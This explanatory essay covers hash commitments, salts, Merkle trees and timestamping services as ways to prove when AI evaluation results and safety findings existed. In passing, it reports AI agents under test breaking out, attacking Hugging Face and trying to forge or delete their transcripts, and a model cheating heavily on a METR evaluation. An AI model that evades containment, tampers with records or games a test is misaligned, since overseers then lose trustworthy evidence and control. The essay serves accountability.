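# Timestamped commitments and priority records for AI safety findings and evaluation results

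## What is a timestamped commitment, and why use one?

A timestamped commitment is a way to prove that a document existed by a certain date without showing it to anyone at the time. The author runs the file through a procedure that turns it into a short string of letters and digits, then posts the string where others can later confirm the date it appeared. When the author later releases the document, anyone can repeat the procedure and check whether the strings match. Scientists have used sealed envelopes for much the same purpose since the eighteenth century. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published such strings in place of software flaws that its model had found and nobody had yet fixed.

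Suppose that on 3 March an evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a model 100 hazardous tasks and the model completes 37. The evaluator writes a report but cannot publish it yet. It expects that in a year or two somebody will ask when there was first reason to worry about this model, and it wants to be able to prove that the answer is 3 March.

The date on an evaluator's own copy will not persuade a sceptic, because whoever controls a computer can set its clock and edit its files. AI systems might edit the files too. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes an incident that year in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out and attacked the company Hugging Face; outside investigators documented attempts to forge, edit or delete the transcripts. Evidence of the date therefore has to come from a source that neither the evaluator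 nor the evaluator's software can alter.

### The terms

The score of 37 out of 100 is an evaluation result, meaning the outcome of a defined test of an AI system together with the conditions under which the tester obtained it. Those conditions can change the outcome greatly. In June, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, and the estimate was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures but more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A record of the number 270 alone would omit the scoring rule needed to interpret it.

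ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's industry department, recommends reporting the test's purpose, method, model version and settings, and uncertainty. In its example, a score of 83 on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The evaluator should include this information in the report before timestamping it, because adding a line later changes the file so that it no longer matches the commitment.

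A safety finding is a discovery that an AI system, or something it has examined, poses a risk. The term is broader than "evaluation result" and covers, for example, the conclusion that a model could help someone do serious harm, or a security hole that a model discovers in a web browser.

The short string comes from a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. If the evaluator changes 37 to 38 in the report, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second report with the same string. An outsider can't run the procedure backwards to recover the report, but can sometimes guess a short or predictable document and check the guess by hashing it.

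Once the author publishes the string, it is a commitment, meaning a short value that fixes the content of a document the author may reveal later or never. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on the cryptographic auditing of AI models, requires a commitment to be hiding (the value leaks nothing about the content) and binding (the author cannot later pass off a different document as the original).

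A hash carries no date, so the evaluator also needs a timestamp, which is evidence from a source other than the author that the hash existed no later than a given time. As Brömme points out, the time on the stamp need not be the time when the event happened. If the evaluator finishes its report on 3 March but doesn't timestamp the hash until 10 March, it can prove only that the report existed by 10 March. The timestamp doesn't show whether the report was finished that week or in January.

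*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) combines these steps to seal forecasts about which areas of science will grow. It hashes the whole list of forecasts and, for some lists, also hashes each entry separately, adding 16 bytes of random data to prevent guessing. It then timestamps a file of these hashes through OpenTimestamps, which ties them to the Bitcoin blockchain. With separate hashes, the forecasters can reveal one entry and keep the rest sealed. The evaluator could do the same with its 100 tasks and later reveal the result of a single harmless task without exposing the other 99.

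A sealed deposit serves a similar purpose without mathematics. The author gives the full document to a custodian, who leaves it unopened and records the date of receipt. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted such envelopes, called *plis cachetés*, since 1735. It still receives about 50 a year, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

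### Reasons to record without publishing

The most obvious reason to withhold details is that they are dangerous. The evaluator's records of 37 completed tasks would also serve as working instructions for those tasks. ISED warns that publishing a misuse test in full would give the public instructions for misuse, though it allows evaluators to share such material securely with the developer or a suitable government body. It also warns that later models may train on published test questions, which would spoil the test. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, withholds hazardous material from its reports and tells readers whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Readers have to take its word for what was left out, but a commitment would at least stop anyone from changing the withheld material later.

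Findings often stay private because somebody else needs time to fix the flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that more than 99% of what it had found was still unpatched. They published hashes for some of the flaws and promised to replace each hash with the underlying document once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after telling the affected party. Repairs can take longer than that. On 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects, and the company knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* also makes the first report private and usually delays publication until the software's maker agrees.

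A contract may forbid publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR understood the company's review to be a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions as a result, but readers have only its word for that. If METR had timestamped a hash of its draft before sending it for review, it could later have shown exactly what the review altered, as long as it was free to show the draft. The wording of an agreement determines whether even a hash may be published. A hash doesn't reveal the content, but publishing one does reveal that something is being withheld.

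People also timestamp unfinished work, usually to establish priority, meaning recognition as the first to have made a discovery. In 1857 the French inventor Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville deposited two envelopes describing a machine for transcribing sound, which he had not yet perfected. According to The Connexion, he realised three years later that others were working in the field and had the envelopes opened.

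A more recent dispute shows what can happen to people without such a record, though having one might not have helped much. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The company began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on a related problem, the forced Euler equations. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Buckmaster said that the announcement forced him to rush out preliminary results he was unhappy with, and that he believed someone had tipped OpenAI off about the pair's approach. OpenAI denies using their work. *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post written the day after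 the announcement, called on mathematicians to demand a record of what prompts OpenAI gave its agents and when, partly to resolve questions about priority.

If Buckmaster and Alpöge had timestamped a hash of their draft in August, they could have shown how far they had got by then, and perhaps taken their time over the writing. But the dispute became bitter over whether anyone at OpenAI, or any of its agents, had seen their work, and the hash would not have helped answer that.

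Finally, the author may fear being disbelieved now or blamed later. Carlini and colleagues conceded that their descriptions of unnamed flaws were hard to verify, and offered the hashes to hold themselves accountable. People sealed results for fear of disbelief long before computers. Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser describe in Pour la Science (2013) how the physician Duchenne de Boulogne explored human muscles with electric current when he was unknown and the hospitals barely tolerated him. He sealed his results and published them only after he had gained some reputation.

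Blame depends on dates even more directly. Under the EU's AI Act, as Brömme summarises it, a provider of a high-risk system generally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. If an employee warned a manager on 3 March but the manager remembers hearing of it in June, the two have opposite interests in what the record shows. The company's interest is mixed, because proving that it found a problem early also reveals how long it waited to report it.

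### Accepted without examination

In all of these cases the author gets a dated record without anyone judging whether the content is correct. For timestamps this is a design rule. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the standard that many timestamping services follow, requires the service to stamp only a hash of the document. The service must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, or name the requester in the stamp. The French Academy can't judge the contents of a sealed envelope either, and has generally accepted whatever people sent.

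This is why the record is quick and inexpensive to make. Hashing a report takes a fraction of a second, whether or not the report is correct, but examining it takes much longer. By April, Carlini and colleagues had figures for 198 bug reports that human experts had checked by hand, out of thousands that the model had produced. NPR reported that mathematicians were still working to understand OpenAI's 166-page manuscript weeks after a computer had checked the proof.

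A timestamped commitment can be good evidence of a date even when the finding is false, as the N-rays affair, recounted in Pour la Science, shows. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which turned out not to exist. Laboratories in England and Germany could not reproduce it. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism the apparatus needed to work, Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. Blondlot published 14 notes on the subject in 1903 and 1904. For four of them, he had deposited a sealed envelope with a very similar title weeks or months earlier. Other scientists also deposited envelopes, and none of the depositors ever asked for one to be opened.

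The evaluator runs the same risk. If a fault caused its scoring software to count refusals as completed tasks, the timestamp on the report would still be valid.

### Four separate claims

When someone produces a hash, a date and a report, it is easy to come away believing more than the evidence supports. At least four different claims are in play:

1. The report existed on 3 March.
2. The evaluator held it on 3 March.
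3. Its content was true: the model really did complete 37 of the 100 tasks under the conditions described.
4. Someone knew on 3 March what the report said.

A bare hash supports none of these claims while the document stays hidden, since the string might be a hash of gibberish or just characters typed at random. Once the evaluator opens the commitment and outside evidence fixes the date of the hash, the claim of existence is secure. Brömme likewise writes that a hash can show that a document existed in a particular form by a particular time and has not changed since, but does not by itself prove authorship, truth or correctness.

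A timestamp alone doesn't prove who had the file. One made to the 2001 standard doesn't identify who requested it, so anyone who gets hold of both the report and the timestamp can present them as their own. A party usually ties a hash to itself by a separate step, such as signing it digitally or publishing it under its own name. Anthropic published its hashes under its own name. Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that the files behind the hashes "could be empty", but that the hashes will let the company show later that it had those files at the time. (Anyone can recognize the hash of an empty file, but not the hash of a file of gibberish.) Publishing a hash still doesn't quite prove possession, because someone else could have computed it and passed it on without the file.

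A timestamp shows that no one invented the claim after the event to fit what happened. The claim could still be an honest mistake or a lie recorded beforehand. Readers can check whether it is true by repeating the test or inspecting the transcripts.

The remaining claim, knowledge, matters most when people ask who knew of a risk and when, but it is also the claim a hash comes least close to showing. A document can exist without anyone having read it. Brömme proposes that software capture and hash the messages and actions of AI agents as they occur, which could fill an archive with dated evidence of a danger before any human looked at it. If an evaluator's software wrote and hashed a report at two in the morning on 3 March, and a researcher first opened it on the 20th, the hash and timestamp would be the same as if the whole staff had read it that night. People also learn things from conversations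 that leave no document.

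## How does a hash commitment work, and how can it mislead?

The evaluator can make a commitment in a few minutes on 3 March and open it in a few more whenever it decides to release the report. Whether the commitment is useful later depends on small choices at the start: how the evaluator writes the file, what it adds before hashing, and which hash function it uses. Even a faultless commitment can mislead people who don't know how many others the same author made.

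### From report to hash

A hash function works on the exact bytes stored in a file, so the hash can change even when the wording doesn't. If somebody opens the report in a word processor a year later and saves it again, the program may write a new modification date into the file, and the hash will no longer match. The evaluator therefore has to settle on one exact sequence of bytes before computing the hash. For a finished document, it can export the file once and keep that copy unchanged.

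Test results are harder, because they are usually stored in data files that programs constantly read and rewrite. The evaluator therefore needs a canonical format, a rule that always produces the same bytes from the same data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, gives such a rule for JSON, a common text format for data. The rule removes the spaces between items, sorts the field names, writes each number in only one way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and uses a single encoding for text.

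The scheme doesn't change how accented letters are stored, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as "e" plus an accent look the same on screen but hash differently. It also forbids two fields with the same name in one object. That is a good rule for any commitment, because a file with one "score" field of 37 and another of 12 has a single hash, but one program might read the score as 37 and another as 12.

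Next the evaluator generates a salt, a string of random bits, and hashes it together with the document:

```
com = H(document, salt)
```

H is the hash function, and com is the commitment the evaluator will publish. A 256-bit salt, which takes 64 characters to write down, is ample.

The comma in that formula is easy to implement incorrectly. If the evaluator joins the report and the salt directly, a report ending "tasks completed: 37" with a salt starting "f2a9" produces the same text as a report ending "tasks completed: 3" with a salt starting "7f2a9". The evaluator could later claim either score, and the hash would match. *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, from the US standards agency NIST, specifies TupleHash, which prevents this by marking where each piece ends, so that ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd") give different hashes. Announcing the salt's length in advance also works, because the two salts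 differ in length by one character.

The evaluator then publishes com somewhere that will fix its date, along with the name of the hash function and the rule for joining the pieces, and stores the file and the salt. To open the commitment, the evaluator hands over both, and the verifier recomputes com. The evaluator can also show the report and salt to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator can check them against the published hash.

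### Two kinds of attacker

Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, defines hiding and binding as games that an attacker tries to win. In the hiding game, the attacker picks two documents, a coin flip decides which one goes into the commitment, and the attacker has to guess which it was. The scheme is hiding if no attacker with realistic computing power can win noticeably more than half the time. In the binding game, the attacker has to produce a single value com and two different documents, each with a salt, that both open it. The scheme is binding if a realistic attacker almost never succeeds.

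The attacker trying to break hiding is an outsider who wants to read the report, while the attacker trying to break binding is the evaluator itself. The evaluator wrote the report, chose the salt, and could prepare for as long as it liked before publishing anything.

No commitment scheme can both hide a document and bind its author to it against someone with unlimited computing power. If several documents match the published value, that person could find two of them and claim to have committed to either. If only one document matches, they could find it by trying every possible document. Commitments therefore rely on searches that would take too long to finish.

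### Guessing the report

A hash without a salt doesn't hide which of two known documents was committed, because an attacker can hash both and see which one matches. For this reason, Halevi and Micali call the bare hash a false solution in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*.

Outsiders seldom have the candidates down to two, but evaluation results follow a pattern. Suppose the evaluator hashes a single line giving the model, the test, the date and the score. An outsider who knows the usual layout might consider 1,000 combinations of model and test name, 365 dates, and the 101 possible scores from 0 to 100:

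```
1,000 × 365 × 101 = 36,865,000
```

An ordinary laptop can hash millions of short lines a second, so it would get through all 37 million in under a minute.

A long report is much harder to guess, unless the guesser already has most of the text. If the evaluator published the report with only the score blacked out, next to an unsalted hash of the full version, any reader could recover the score in at most 101 tries. A reviewer who had seen a draft missing only the final number could do the same.

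Preimage resistance does not rule this out. NIST's *Hash Functions* defines it to mean that, given a randomly chosen hash value, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. In the standard formal definition, which *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* (Rogaway and Shrimpton, 2004) sets out alongside several variants, the attacker is given the hash of an input drawn at random from all strings of a given length. Evaluation results are not drawn that way, so a function can meet the definition and still give no protection to a line with 37 million plausible versions.

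The salt supplies the missing randomness. Each of the 37 million candidate lines could now go with any of 2^256 salts, a number with 78 digits, and an attacker who guesses the right line can't confirm it without the right salt. In Rotem's analysis, an attacker who computes q hashes wins the hiding game with a probability of at most

```
1/2 + q / (2^256 − q)
```

Even with 2^80 hashes, about a trillion trillion, the attacker's advantage over a coin flip is roughly 1 in 2^176.

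This works only while the salt is secret. The term "salt" can cause confusion, because websites that store hashed passwords keep each salt in the open beside its hash. A public salt stops a thief from using one precomputed table of guesses against every user, but it wouldn't slow a search aimed at one report. Websites also use deliberately slow hash functions, which would help the evaluator less than a secret salt. At a minute per guess, one processor core would take 70 years to make 37 million guesses, but a thousand cores would finish in under four weeks.

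Rotem's bound also treats the hash function's outputs as perfectly random, which no real function's are. Halevi and Micali point out that collision resistance alone would not justify the bound, since a collision-resistant function could still leak some bits of the document, even with a salt. Their scheme closes this gap by adding randomness differently. The evaluator hashes the report to a short string s, draws a longer random string x, picks at random a simple function h for which h(x) = s, and publishes h together with the hash of x. Halevi and Micali prove that even a reader with unlimited computing power learns almost nothing about s. An evaluator who uses SHA-256 or SHA-3 with a long secret salt lacks such a proof, but no attack that exploits the gap is known.

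### Swapping the report

The salt does nothing to stop the evaluator from opening its commitment to a different report. That depends on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same hash, and the difficulty varies enormously with what the attacker is free to choose. NIST lists these strengths for SHA3-224, a version of the SHA-3 hash function with 224-bit output:

| Property | The attacker starts with | The attacker must find | Work |
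|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | a hash | any input that produces it | 2^224 |
| Second-preimage resistance | a fixed document | a different input with the same hash | 2^224 |
| Collision resistance | a free choice of everything | any two inputs with the same hash | 2^112 |

Jacobs and Daemen (2017), in *Computer Security*, illustrate second-preimage resistance with a contract. Alice and Bob agree on a contract for 300,000 euros, print its hash, sign the printout and leave it with a notary. If Bob could construct a second contract for 500,000 euros with the same hash, he could sue Alice using the notary's printout as evidence. A sound hash function makes it infeasible to find a second document that matches the hash of an existing one.

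Now suppose Bob drafts the contract himself. Before anyone prints a hash, he can write a cheap version and an expensive version, then vary the wording of both until he finds a pair with the same hash. An evaluator could do the same with two reports, because it also writes the document being hashed. Binding the evaluator to one report therefore requires collision resistance, meaning that it is infeasible to find any two documents with the same hash. Such pairs are far easier to find than a second document that matches the hash of a given one.

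Shared birthdays are common for the same reason. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, so two of them are more likely than not to share a birthday. Someone who computes q hashes has about q²/2 pairs to compare. Each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^224, so a match becomes likely once q reaches about 2^112, the square root of 2^224. Even a machine computing a billion billion hashes a second would need about 160 million years to compute that many. With 2^80 hashes, the evaluator's chance of success would be at most about 1 in 2^64.

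People confuse preimage resistance with collision resistance. Carlini and colleagues, who used SHA3-224 for Anthropic's hashes, say they rely on preimage resistance and that binding holds "for similar reasons". The hashes do bind Anthropic, but because of collision resistance. Rogaway and Shrimpton show that a hash function can be preimage resistant without being collision resistant. They alter a good hash function to ignore the last bit of every file. The altered function is about as hard to run backwards as the original, yet anyone can produce two files with the same hash by flipping that bit.

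The distinction also matters for old commitments. If somebody discovers in 2035 how to find SHA-256 collisions, an evaluator that published its hash in 2026 can't use the discovery to swap its report, because the hash is already fixed and the evaluator would need a second preimage. Its commitment remains binding as long as it can prove that it published the hash before anyone had the method. A commitment made with SHA-256 in 2035 would prove very little.

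### Twelve predictions with one hash

On 30 November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict who would win. They said they would keep the name secret to avoid influencing voters, but they published an MD5 hash of the document containing it. MD5 was still widely used, although Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues had found collisions in it three years earlier.

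Further down the same web page, they explained that they had prepared twelve PDF files, all with the published hash and each naming a different winner. The names included Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. After the election, they could have released the file naming the actual winner and discarded the others.

MD5 reads a file block by block and updates an internal state after each block. If two files bring MD5 to the same state and are identical from then on, they will have the same hash. The researchers could take two files with different beginnings and compute random-looking data for each that brought MD5 to the same state. They hid this data in an image that the PDF doesn't display.

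Each such collision merges two files, or two groups of already merged files, into one group, so joining all twelve files took eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and one PC. The researchers had started with eight candidates and added four more, including Al Gore, after the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize was announced.

Nobody could have detected the fraud by examining the released file. Each of the twelve files contains only one candidate's name, even at the level of individual bits, and nothing in it shows that the other eleven exist. Signing the hash gave no protection, because the digital signature that Stevens and colleagues published on it was valid for all twelve files. With MD5, an evaluator could prepare an alarming report and a reassuring report with the same hash in a couple of days, and choose later which one to claim it had written on 3 March.

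That method requires the cheat to write every version in advance. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2005) had already described one that avoids this. The attacker first does a great deal of computing to build a large set of internal states that all lead to one final hash, then publishes that hash. After the event, the attacker writes the true outcome at the top of a new file and searches for filler text that brings the file to one of the prepared states. The attacker already has the remaining filler, which leads from that state to the published hash.

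The Cryptopals programming exercise *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack* applies this to the scores of all 2,430 games in a baseball season. There are far too many possible outcomes for anyone to prepare a file for each. Kelsey and Kohno estimate that the attack takes about 2^87 steps for a 128-bit hash such as MD5, so this version takes much more computation than the PlayStation stunt did.

Neither trick is feasible with SHA-256 or SHA-3. A reader can often spot a weak function from the length of the published string, which is 32 characters for MD5, 40 for SHA-1, 56 for SHA3-224 and 64 for SHA-256. NIST rates SHA-1's collision resistance at less than 80 bits, compared with 128 for SHA-256, and disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

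### Sealing every outcome

A forecaster can cheat even with a strong hash function. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. The forecaster can write out all 1,024, give each its own salt, hash them with SHA-256 and publish the hashes in scattered places. Once the answers are known, the forecaster opens the one commitment that got all ten right and doesn't mention the other 1,023. The opened commitment passes every check. Anyone who sees only that forecast will think the forecaster had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting every answer right by guessing, when one of the forecasts was certain to be perfect.

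This is selective opening, and an evaluator needs only two documents to do it. It seals one report concluding that the model is dangerous and another concluding that it is safe, and opens whichever suits it later. (Cryptographers also use the term for a different problem, in which an attacker chooses which of many commitments to see opened. That is the sense in Xiao, in *Round-optimal black-box statistically binding selective-opening secure commitments*.)

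The binding property doesn't stop an evaluator from leaving a commitment to an awkward result unopened, because it only ensures that each commitment has one opening. In many cryptographic protocols, the other party can respond to a refusal to open by stopping. Rotem's example is a coin flip between two people in different offices. Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces a bit of his own, Alice opens hers, and the two bits together decide the result. If Alice refuses to open, Bob calls off the flip. When an evaluator leaves a hash unopened, there is usually no other party waiting for it, and few people may even remember that the hash exists.

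The best remedy is for the author to publish the number of commitments and promise to open or account for each one by a stated date. The author can number them in a single signed series and include the previous commitment's hash in each document, so that readers of any opened document can check whether an earlier commitment is missing from the list. An evaluator that had sealed both verdicts would then have to produce both.

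A numbered series still covers only the commitments that the author discloses, and nobody can rule out another set under a different name. A single opened hash is therefore good evidence that a document existed but poor evidence that its author had foresight. The evidence of foresight is especially weak for a one-line verdict, which is easy to write in two versions. A report with full transcripts of 100 attempted tasks is harder to fake in two versions, though less so now that a language model can write plausible transcripts in bulk.

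### Opening one entry

An evaluator that wants to be able to open its 100 tasks one at a time doesn't have to publish 100 separate hashes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets it publish just one. With four tasks the tree looks like this:

```
                 root = H(h12, h34)
                /                  \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /         \            /         \
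      h1          h2         h3          h4
```

At the bottom of the tree, h1 is the hash of the first task's entry with its own salt, h2 is the hash of the second with its own salt, and so on. The evaluator hashes these in pairs, hashes the two results together, and publishes only the root.

To open the third task, the evaluator hands over that entry, its salt, and the two hashes h4 and h12. The verifier:

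1. hashes the entry and its salt to get h3;
2. hashes h3 with h4 to get h34;
3. hashes h12 with h34 and compares the result with the published root.

If they match, the third entry was in the tree when the evaluator published the root, and the verifier has learned nothing about the content of the other three. The opening stays short as the tree grows, because doubling the number of entries adds one hash. With 100 tasks the evaluator hands over at most seven hashes, and with a million entries about twenty. The ParallelHash function in NIST's publication speeds up the hashing of long files with a flatter arrangement, in which it hashes each block separately and then hashes all the results together. If the evaluator arranged its 100 tasks that way, it would have to hand over the hashes of the other 99 to open one.

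Each entry must have its own salt. Opening the third task exposes h4, and the fourth entry probably records one of only two results, completed or failed. Without a salt, the verifier could hash both and see which one matches h4. A single salt shared by all four entries would be no better, because opening the third task would reveal it.

Trees also make selective opening easier to disguise. The forecaster could put all 1,024 forecasts under a single root, which the public would see as one commitment, and then open only the one that came true by handing over ten hashes. A careful verifier would notice that ten hashes imply a tree with room for about 1,024 entries, but wouldn't learn what the others contained. Similarly, an evaluator that wanted a model to look harmless could open only the tasks the model failed.

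The check is safer when someone other than the evaluator picks the entries at random, after the evaluator has published the root. If 10 of the 100 entries contradict the test transcripts, an auditor who opens 20 entries at random and compares them with the transcripts has about a 90% chance of finding at least one contradiction.

### Copied hashes and lost salts

A published hash is only a string of characters, so anyone can post it again as their own. A rival could copy the evaluator's hash on 4 March. Once the evaluator releases the report and the salt, the rival can use them to open its own copy and claim that it reached the same finding independently. If the evaluator can prove that it published first, the rival loses any claim to priority, but it could still appear to have known of the risk in early March.

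Signing the hash doesn't stop a rival from copying it and claiming it, because the rival can replace the signature with its own. The evaluator has to put its identity inside the document before hashing, so that the copied hash matches a report that names the evaluator. Since anyone can type a name, a better option is to include a digital signature in the file, made with a private key that the evaluator can later show to be its own. Even this doesn't protect against a thief who gets the report before the evaluator commits to it, since the thief can put in a different name and hash the altered version.

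Some other kinds of commitment allow copying with changes. In the Pedersen scheme, which Rotem also describes, the commitment to a number x with a random number r is

```
com = g^r · h^x
```

where g and h are public elements of a mathematical group. A rival who multiplies com by h gets g^r · h^(x+1), a valid commitment to x + 1, without knowing x. Contract bidding is one of the uses that Halevi and Micali suggest for commitments. There the rival could bid exactly one unit more than a competitor whose bid it had never seen, and open its own bid as soon as the competitor opened theirs.

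A copier has no known way to do this with SHA-3. SHA-256 does let someone compute the hash of an unseen file with material added to the end, but the extended file would still begin with the original, including its author's name.

The evaluator also has to keep the file and the salt for as long as it may need to prove the date, possibly many years. If it loses the salt, it can't prove the date even with the complete report, because recovering the salt would mean searching 2^256 possibilities. If even one byte of the report changes, the hash no longer matches. It makes sense to keep several copies in different places and to try a full opening on the day of the commitment, while mistakes are still easy to fix. The salt needs as much protection as the report, because anyone who obtains it can test guesses about the report's contents against the hash.

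A laboratory that regrets a finding can delete the salt and claim it was lost. The hash is then useless, and outsiders can't tell whether the loss was accidental. To prevent this, someone outside the laboratory's control must also hold a copy of the salt.

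## What proves the date?

A hash doesn't contain a date, and the evaluator controls the dates on its own files. Git, which many developers use to track changes to their files, stores dates with every change, but it takes them from the author's machine and lets the author override them. Each change also contains the hash of the one before, which fixes their order, but an author can rebuild the whole history with new dates in minutes.

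Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, observed that the numbered, sewn-in pages of a laboratory notebook are hard to replace without leaving traces, whereas a digital file can be changed without leaving any. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, gave two rules for dating a document. To show that it existed before some moment, its author must use it to cause an event that other people can observe. To show that it was created after some moment, the author must include in it a report of something nobody could have predicted.

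Publishing a hash is the kind of event the "before" rule requires. Publishing methods differ mainly in who observes the event and how accurately that observer records the time.

### Asking an authority to sign the hash

A timestamp authority is an organisation that signs hashes together with the current time. Under the 2001 standard, also known as RFC 3161, the exchange goes like this:

1. The evaluator sends the hash, the name of the hash function and a large random number.
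2. The authority adds the time and a serial number, copies in the random number, and signs the result with a key it uses for nothing else.
3. The evaluator checks the signature, the hash and the random number, and keeps the signed result, known as a token.

The random number shows that the token is a fresh reply and not a resent old one. Anyone with the authority's certificate can check the token years later without contacting the authority.

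A token gives the time to the second or finer, and can also include the accuracy of that time. If a token reads 14:01:10 with an accuracy of one second, the authority made it between 14:01:09 and 14:01:11. According to Adams and colleagues, unless an authority guarantees the order of its tokens, a reader can tell which of two tokens came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies.

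A sceptic has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its protection of the key. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that neither the hash nor the signature stops an authority from signing a false date to help a client. A thief with the key could do the same. Adams and colleagues warn that after such a theft nobody can trust any token signed with that key, although a full record of issued tokens might help separate the genuine ones from the backdated ones. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, because a forger would then need both keys.

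### Tying each stamp to its neighbours

Haber and Stornetta wanted a service that couldn't issue a false date even if it tried. Their solution was to put part of each client's certificate into the next client's. For the nth request, the service signs

```
C(n) = ( n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n) )
L(n) = ( t(n−1), id(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1)) )
```

where t is the time, id is the client's number, y is the hash the client submitted, and L is the link to the request before. Once the next request comes in, the service also tells the client who made it.

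If the evaluator makes request 500 and a bakery makes request 501, the bakery's certificate contains the evaluator's hash. A sceptic can ask the bakery for its certificate, then ask whoever made request 502, and so on. The service can't backdate a new report to 3 March, because other clients already hold the certificates from that day and none of them contains the new hash. It can't date a report to next week either, because that certificate would have to contain hashes clients haven't submitted yet. The service could still invent a long run of fake clients and hope the sceptic gives up before reaching a real one.

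Linked timestamping places a request only between the requests on either side of it, so a busy service gives more precise dates than a quiet one. It also needs the clients who made neighbouring requests to keep their certificates and answer questions about them years later. Haber and Stornetta therefore described a version that links each request to several neighbours, so that a sceptic needs an answer from only one of them.

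They also proposed a scheme with no central service. The hash determines which k members of a large group must sign and date it. If a fraction ε of the members are willing to lie, a cheat has to try about (1/ε)^k hashes before finding one that selects only liars. With 10% liars and 10 witnesses, that is 10 billion tries. An evaluator can get a new hash for the same report by changing the salt, so a laptop might finish the search in hours. With 30 witnesses the number rises to 10^30, which is too many to try.

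Bayer and colleagues replaced the chain with a Merkle tree. The service combines all of a day's hashes into one root and prints it in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries preserve on microfilm. A client who keeps its own document and the few hashes connecting it to the root no longer needs the service or other clients to prove the date. This method dates the document only to the day, but a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in many libraries.

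### Public logs

A transparency log is a public online list to which its operator can only add entries. It serves much the same purpose as publishing in a newspaper, without the wait for the next day's edition. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, as an example of such a log that outsiders can audit. Rekor, a log from the Sigstore project, records signatures on software.

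The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root each time the tree grows. Outsiders save these roots and ask for a short proof that each new tree still contains everything in the old one. If the operator deletes or edits the evaluator's entry, it can no longer produce that proof.

Certificate Transparency accepts only website certificates, so the evaluator would submit a signed hash to Rekor and keep the proof that the log includes it. If the date on an entry comes from the operator's clock, it is no stronger evidence than a timestamp authority's token. But if on 4 March an outsider saved a root hash covering the entry, the entry existed by that date even if the operator's clock was wrong.

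A dishonest operator might show one tree to the evaluator and another to everyone else, so people watching the log need to compare the roots they see. Brömme notes that if an organisation runs the log of its own records, the log may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the organisation.

A public log also offers some protection against the selective opening described earlier, because a reader can count the commitments the evaluator made with a given key, though not those it made with other keys.

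### Anchoring in Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps avoids relying on any one operator by putting hashes into the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers copy and check. Its servers are free and need no registration, according to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*. The Bitcoin developer Peter Todd described the steps when he announced the system:

1. A program on the evaluator's computer hashes the report, mixes in random data and sends the resulting hash to the servers.
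2. The servers combine everything they receive within one second into a Merkle tree and pass its root to a "calendar", a server that promises to get the root into Bitcoin and keep the finished proof indefinitely.
3. The calendar combines many roots into one hash and puts it in a Bitcoin transaction.
4. Miners, the participants who extend the blockchain, include the transaction in a block. The block's header contains a time and a root covering all of the block's transactions.

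The finished proof is a list of simple operations, such as "add these bytes, then hash", that leads from the report to the header. The verifier repeats the operations and checks the result against a copy of Bitcoin's headers. Todd's example starts from a file containing the words "Hello World!" and ends at block 358,391, from 28 May 2015.

Submitting a hash takes about a second, but Bitcoin takes a few hours to confirm it. Miners set the time in each block's header, and the network only requires it to be roughly right. Todd thinks this time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly accurate to within a day. A calendar can't create a false proof, although it can go offline. No single organisation can forge the date, because inserting a hash into an old block would mean redoing the computing work behind that block and every later one.

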